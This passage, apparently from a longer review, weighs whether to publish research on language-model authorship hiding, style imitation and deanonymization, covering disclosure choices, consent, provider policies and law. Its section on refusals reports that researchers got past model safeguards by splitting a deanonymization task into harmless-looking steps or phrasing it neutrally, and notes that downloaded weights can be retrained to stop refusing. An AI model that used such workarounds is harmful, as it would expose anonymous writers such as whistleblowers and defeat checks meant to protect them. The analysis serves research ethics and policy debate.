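1. Anyone with modest means can already carry out these attacks at little cost, using openly available models of at most 11 billion parameters.
2. Malicious people may already be doing so.
3. Accurate authorship software is not enough. Researchers must also test it against realistic attacks, so that malicious people can't evade it.
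4. The benefits of the work therefore outweigh the risks.

The claim about cost is largely right. Mistral has 7 billion parameters, DIPPER has 11 billion, and anyone can download both. (Mixtral, which they used for some imitations, is well above the limit, but it did only slightly better than Mistral.)

However, people who have a model may not know how to use it well. The paper prints the instructions that the researchers gave Mistral, and on fan fiction the best one hid authors 60 percentage points more often than the plain one. Publication could help somebody who would otherwise have used the plain instruction by that much. On tweets it would help by only 2 points, because the plain instruction already worked well. People can also try different instructions themselves, but they won't know which one worked unless they have a verifier to test the results.

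The suggestion that attackers may already use these methods is weaker. The statement gives no evidence for it, and official fraud records contain little sign of imitated writing style. Even if some skilled attackers do use the methods, publication could spread them to less skilled people. Solaiman and colleagues expected their own release decisions to affect mainly attackers of low and middling ability.

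The need for realistic tests is the best part of the argument for publication. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish its accuracy on paraphrased text, and an analyst who doesn't know its error rate may mislead a court. But Alperin and colleagues tested attacks, not countermeasures, so the benefit depends on someone else developing a defence.

The argument also assumes that the people using the verifier are the defenders. Alperin and colleagues have propaganda campaigns in mind, in which a verifier might reveal that one person wrote posts under several names. Privacy research reverses the roles, so a better verifier is a threat. Zhang and Zhang call it an attack when software identifies a journalist, and a defence when a rewrite prevents this. Alperin and colleagues don't mention writers with a good reason to hide in their ethics statement. The US Air Force supported their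 work, which may help to explain the emphasis, though it's no reason to doubt the results. Hovy and Spruit singled out military funding as a topic the field should discuss.

The final step requires a comparison that the statement doesn't make. Publishing does more good than harm if

$$D\,\Delta q\,b > A\,\Delta p\,h$$

where $A$ is the number of people who would misuse the finding, $\Delta p$ is how much publication raises each one's chance of success, and $h$ is the harm from each success. On the other side, $D$ is the number of people who would use the finding protectively, $\Delta q$ is how much publication improves their chance of preventing a harm, and $b$ is the benefit each time they do.

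The claim that the attacks take few resources and little skill is a reason to think $\Delta p$ is small. But if everybody already knows about an attack, defenders do too, and $\Delta q$ is also small. The argument for publication therefore works only if publication teaches defenders more than attackers. There is some reason to expect this of measurements, because an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender needs to know how often the software fails, on what kind of text and at which threshold. This defence of publication is an inference, and it justifies publishing success rates more clearly than the instructions that produced them.

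### Publishing the finding and withholding the method

Researchers who identify anonymous people have made a similar argument but usually publish less. In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model with web search to look for the research the scientists had described. Of the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, Li matched six to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

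Li judged that publication would add little risk, because the tools were widely available and needed no special skill, but still withheld the prompts, the code and the names. Within a day of the dataset's release, Li wrote to Anthropic, suggesting that it take the dataset down and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more as of 8 January 2026.

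Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody can repair the weakness, as when a software company sends every customer a patch. Anthropic could have withdrawn the transcripts, but not the copies people had already downloaded. For most anonymous writing, there is no single organisation to warn, because the posts are spread across many websites and archives.

Withholding the method did not stop another expert group. A month later, Lermen and colleagues reported an attack on the same transcripts using their own agent. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, and the group judged nine of those names correct, though they couldn't fully verify them. They also withheld their code, prompts and data, which may still deter people with less skill or patience. They argue for publishing the finding now, while the attack still takes some effort, so that people have time to respond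 before it becomes easy for everyone.

The table shows what several projects published and what they say they withheld.

| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Alperin and colleagues | Results, examples and prompts | – |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Results, examples and prompts | – |
| Li | Results and an outline of the method | Prompts, code and names |
| Lermen and colleagues | Results and a description of the method | Prompts, code and processed data |
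| *FAVoR* | Overall results | Authors' texts, imitations of them and author-specific models |
| Solaiman and colleagues | GPT-2 in four stages, and a detector | The larger models, for up to nine months |

*FAVoR* (2026) studies how to adapt a language model to many people's styles using small add-on modules, each of which makes the model write more like one author. Withholding these modules is easier to justify than withholding a success rate, because anyone who downloads a finished module can skip the work of collecting the target's writing and training a model. Someone who only learns that fine-tuning works still has to do both. It is also hard to think of a reason for strangers to have a module for a private person who hasn't agreed to it.

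A trained verifier such as LUAR is a harder case. Anyone can download it, which helps forensic researchers but would also help an employer looking for a whistleblower. Withholding LUAR would also have made hiding harder, because the rewriting program AAST uses it to choose the safest version of a post. An easy-to-use service raises further concerns. Solaiman and colleagues worried that a simple interface would help unskilled attackers more than the model itself would, as an app had done for fake videos.

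Withholding material also makes mistakes harder to find. Wang, Juola and Riddell could recheck only the parts of the 2012 disguise experiment whose texts had survived. One compromise is to share sensitive material with selected researchers under an agreement, as OpenAI did. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner, and each additional partner made a leak more likely.

### Should hiding and imitating have the same rules?

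Both abilities have legitimate uses. Gupta and Ishihara mention protecting vulnerable writers from identification, helping people learn to write in a new genre, and adapting a text to a particular audience. The most common consensual use of imitation is probably an assistant that drafts emails in its user's voice. Such an assistant could also help someone who finds typing difficult by expanding a few words into a message that still sounds like them. Imitation is also used in pastiche, which readers enjoy because they recognize the imitation.

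Whether an imitation is harmful depends largely on whether the person imitated has agreed and whether the reader knows.

| | The reader knows | The reader doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The person imitated agrees | A draft labelled as an assistant's work | An email or speech drafted in the sender's own voice |
| The person imitated doesn't agree | Parody | A forged payment request |

Labelled drafts and forgeries are easy to judge, but other uses are harder. Many people accept a ghostwritten speech because the speaker takes responsibility for it, but they might object to a condolence letter that a model wrote in a friend's voice. Parody deceives nobody, but an unlimited supply of good imitations could still hurt a living novelist's sales.

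When a tool only hides who wrote a text, there is no second person whose consent could settle whether the use is acceptable. Harmful uses include stalking a former partner from new accounts, returning to a forum after a ban, and posting dozens of reviews that seem to come from different customers. In each case the act is already wrong, and the disguise makes the person harder to catch. In a forgery, the false identity is also what persuades the victim, and the forgery harms the person whose name it uses even if nobody loses money.

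Tools that imitate a particular person's writing may need a stricter rule than tools that hide who wrote a text. Researchers could release tools that move a text towards a group average, as StyleRemix does, but release a tool for imitating a particular living person only with that person's consent. No work discussed here proposes exactly this rule, though *FAVoR* comes close for imitation. It recommends the author's consent, disclosure to the people affected, controls on access, and safeguards against writing as someone else without permission.

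Hiding an author's identity and imitating someone else are harder to separate in the technology. A program that can rewrite a text to resemble any set of samples can imitate a group or a single person. Rivera Soto and colleagues steered their system towards the styles of random individuals, but only to avoid detection. A rule would therefore have to apply to the choice of target, which the user makes after downloading the program. Hiding can also harm third parties by shifting suspicion onto an innocent person.

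### Provider policies and refusals

Companies that offer models online set rules for their use. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids deceptively impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy also forbade passing off a model's output as human-written. Rules like Google's sensibly target deception and leave room for parody. But the model usually receives only a request and some writing samples, and the deception happens later, when the user sends the text.

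Gupta and Ishihara had to leave Perplexity out of their study of imitated reviews because it repeatedly refused on policy and legal grounds. The six models they tested all complied. The samples didn't show whether the reviewer was the user or had agreed to be imitated, so the same request could have come from an honest customer or from someone forging reviews.

Models respond similarly to requests to identify an author. While building their agent on GPT-4.1, Zhang and Zhang found that the model typically refused only when a request openly asked it to deanonymize somebody, and often went ahead when they described the task more neutrally. They give no refusal rate. Li got past safeguards by dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless. Lermen and colleagues didn't need to divide the task, but their agent named nobody for 22 of the 33 scientists. They count refusals together with cases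 where the agent was unsure, so it's unclear how often it refused. All of these observations predate the newest models, which may behave differently.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block identification, because their own system consists of ordinary summarizing, searching and ranking. Style hiding is even harder to block, since rewriting a text more clearly is one of the most common requests models get. A provider that refused every request that might conceal an author would turn away many people who only wanted editing, as well as whistleblowers trying to stay anonymous.

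Providers could ask for proof of consent before imitating someone's writing. For example, a service could accept samples only from an email account that the user has shown they control. This would stop a stranger with a few copied messages, but not an intruder who had taken over the account. Close monitoring of users also adds to the records that could expose a whistleblower in court.

None of these measures can be enforced on a model that people can download. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, or start from a base model that was never trained to refuse. Requests stay on the user's own computer, so the developer cannot monitor them and has no account to suspend. A licence can forbid impersonation, but the developer can act only after finding out about a breach. Kaffee and colleagues describe research on building resistance to particular tasks into a model. This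 might work for a narrow task, but imitation is a poor candidate because a model uses the same skill to follow any example of tone or format.

Limits on access to people's writing would affect downloadable models too, because they need samples to imitate or compare. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly programs can collect users' posts, watch for automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures could make it more expensive to search a whole platform, but they would do little to stop someone who needs only a few messages by one person, and they would not affect copies already in circulation.

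### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two rules on generated text. Providers must mark their systems' output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output, so the deadline for those systems depends on whether lawmakers adopted or changed that proposal.

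Neither duty has much to do with imitation. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, but not text, and the duty to disclose doesn't apply to private emails or to people using AI for personal purposes. The marking duty exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's text or its meaning. A good obfuscator is meant to preserve meaning, so its developer might argue that it is exempt. That argument would be harder to make for a system that writes forged messages from scratch. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems from these duties, but a user who runs one at home may be able to switch the marking off.

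Fraud law covers forged messages regardless of their style. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false statement in order to gain money or cause a loss. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences through electronic communication. Someone who pretends to be a supplier and asks for payment can be guilty under either law, even if they imitate the supplier's writing badly.

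Laws on likeness are a worse fit. California's statute protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness from commercial use without consent, and Tennessee strengthened its protection of voices in 2024, but neither law lists writing style. Copyright generally protects an author's words but not their style, so the sentences Gemini copied could raise a copyright question that new sentences in the same reviewer's style would not.

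Courts can still act when an imitation appears under the wrong name. In 1998 the English politician Alan Clark sued the publisher of London's *Evening Standard* over a parody of his published diaries. The column identified its real writer, but Clark's name and photograph were at the top. The High Court found that a substantial number of readers were likely to think Clark had written it, and ruled in his favour. The court objected to the false attribution, and the newspaper could have continued the parody by making the real authorship clear enough.

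Anonymous writing has some legal protection. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets, and a 2019 EU directive requires organisations to keep confidential the identity of whistleblowers who report through official channels. But an anonymous threat is still a crime, and a court can order a platform to disclose who sent it.
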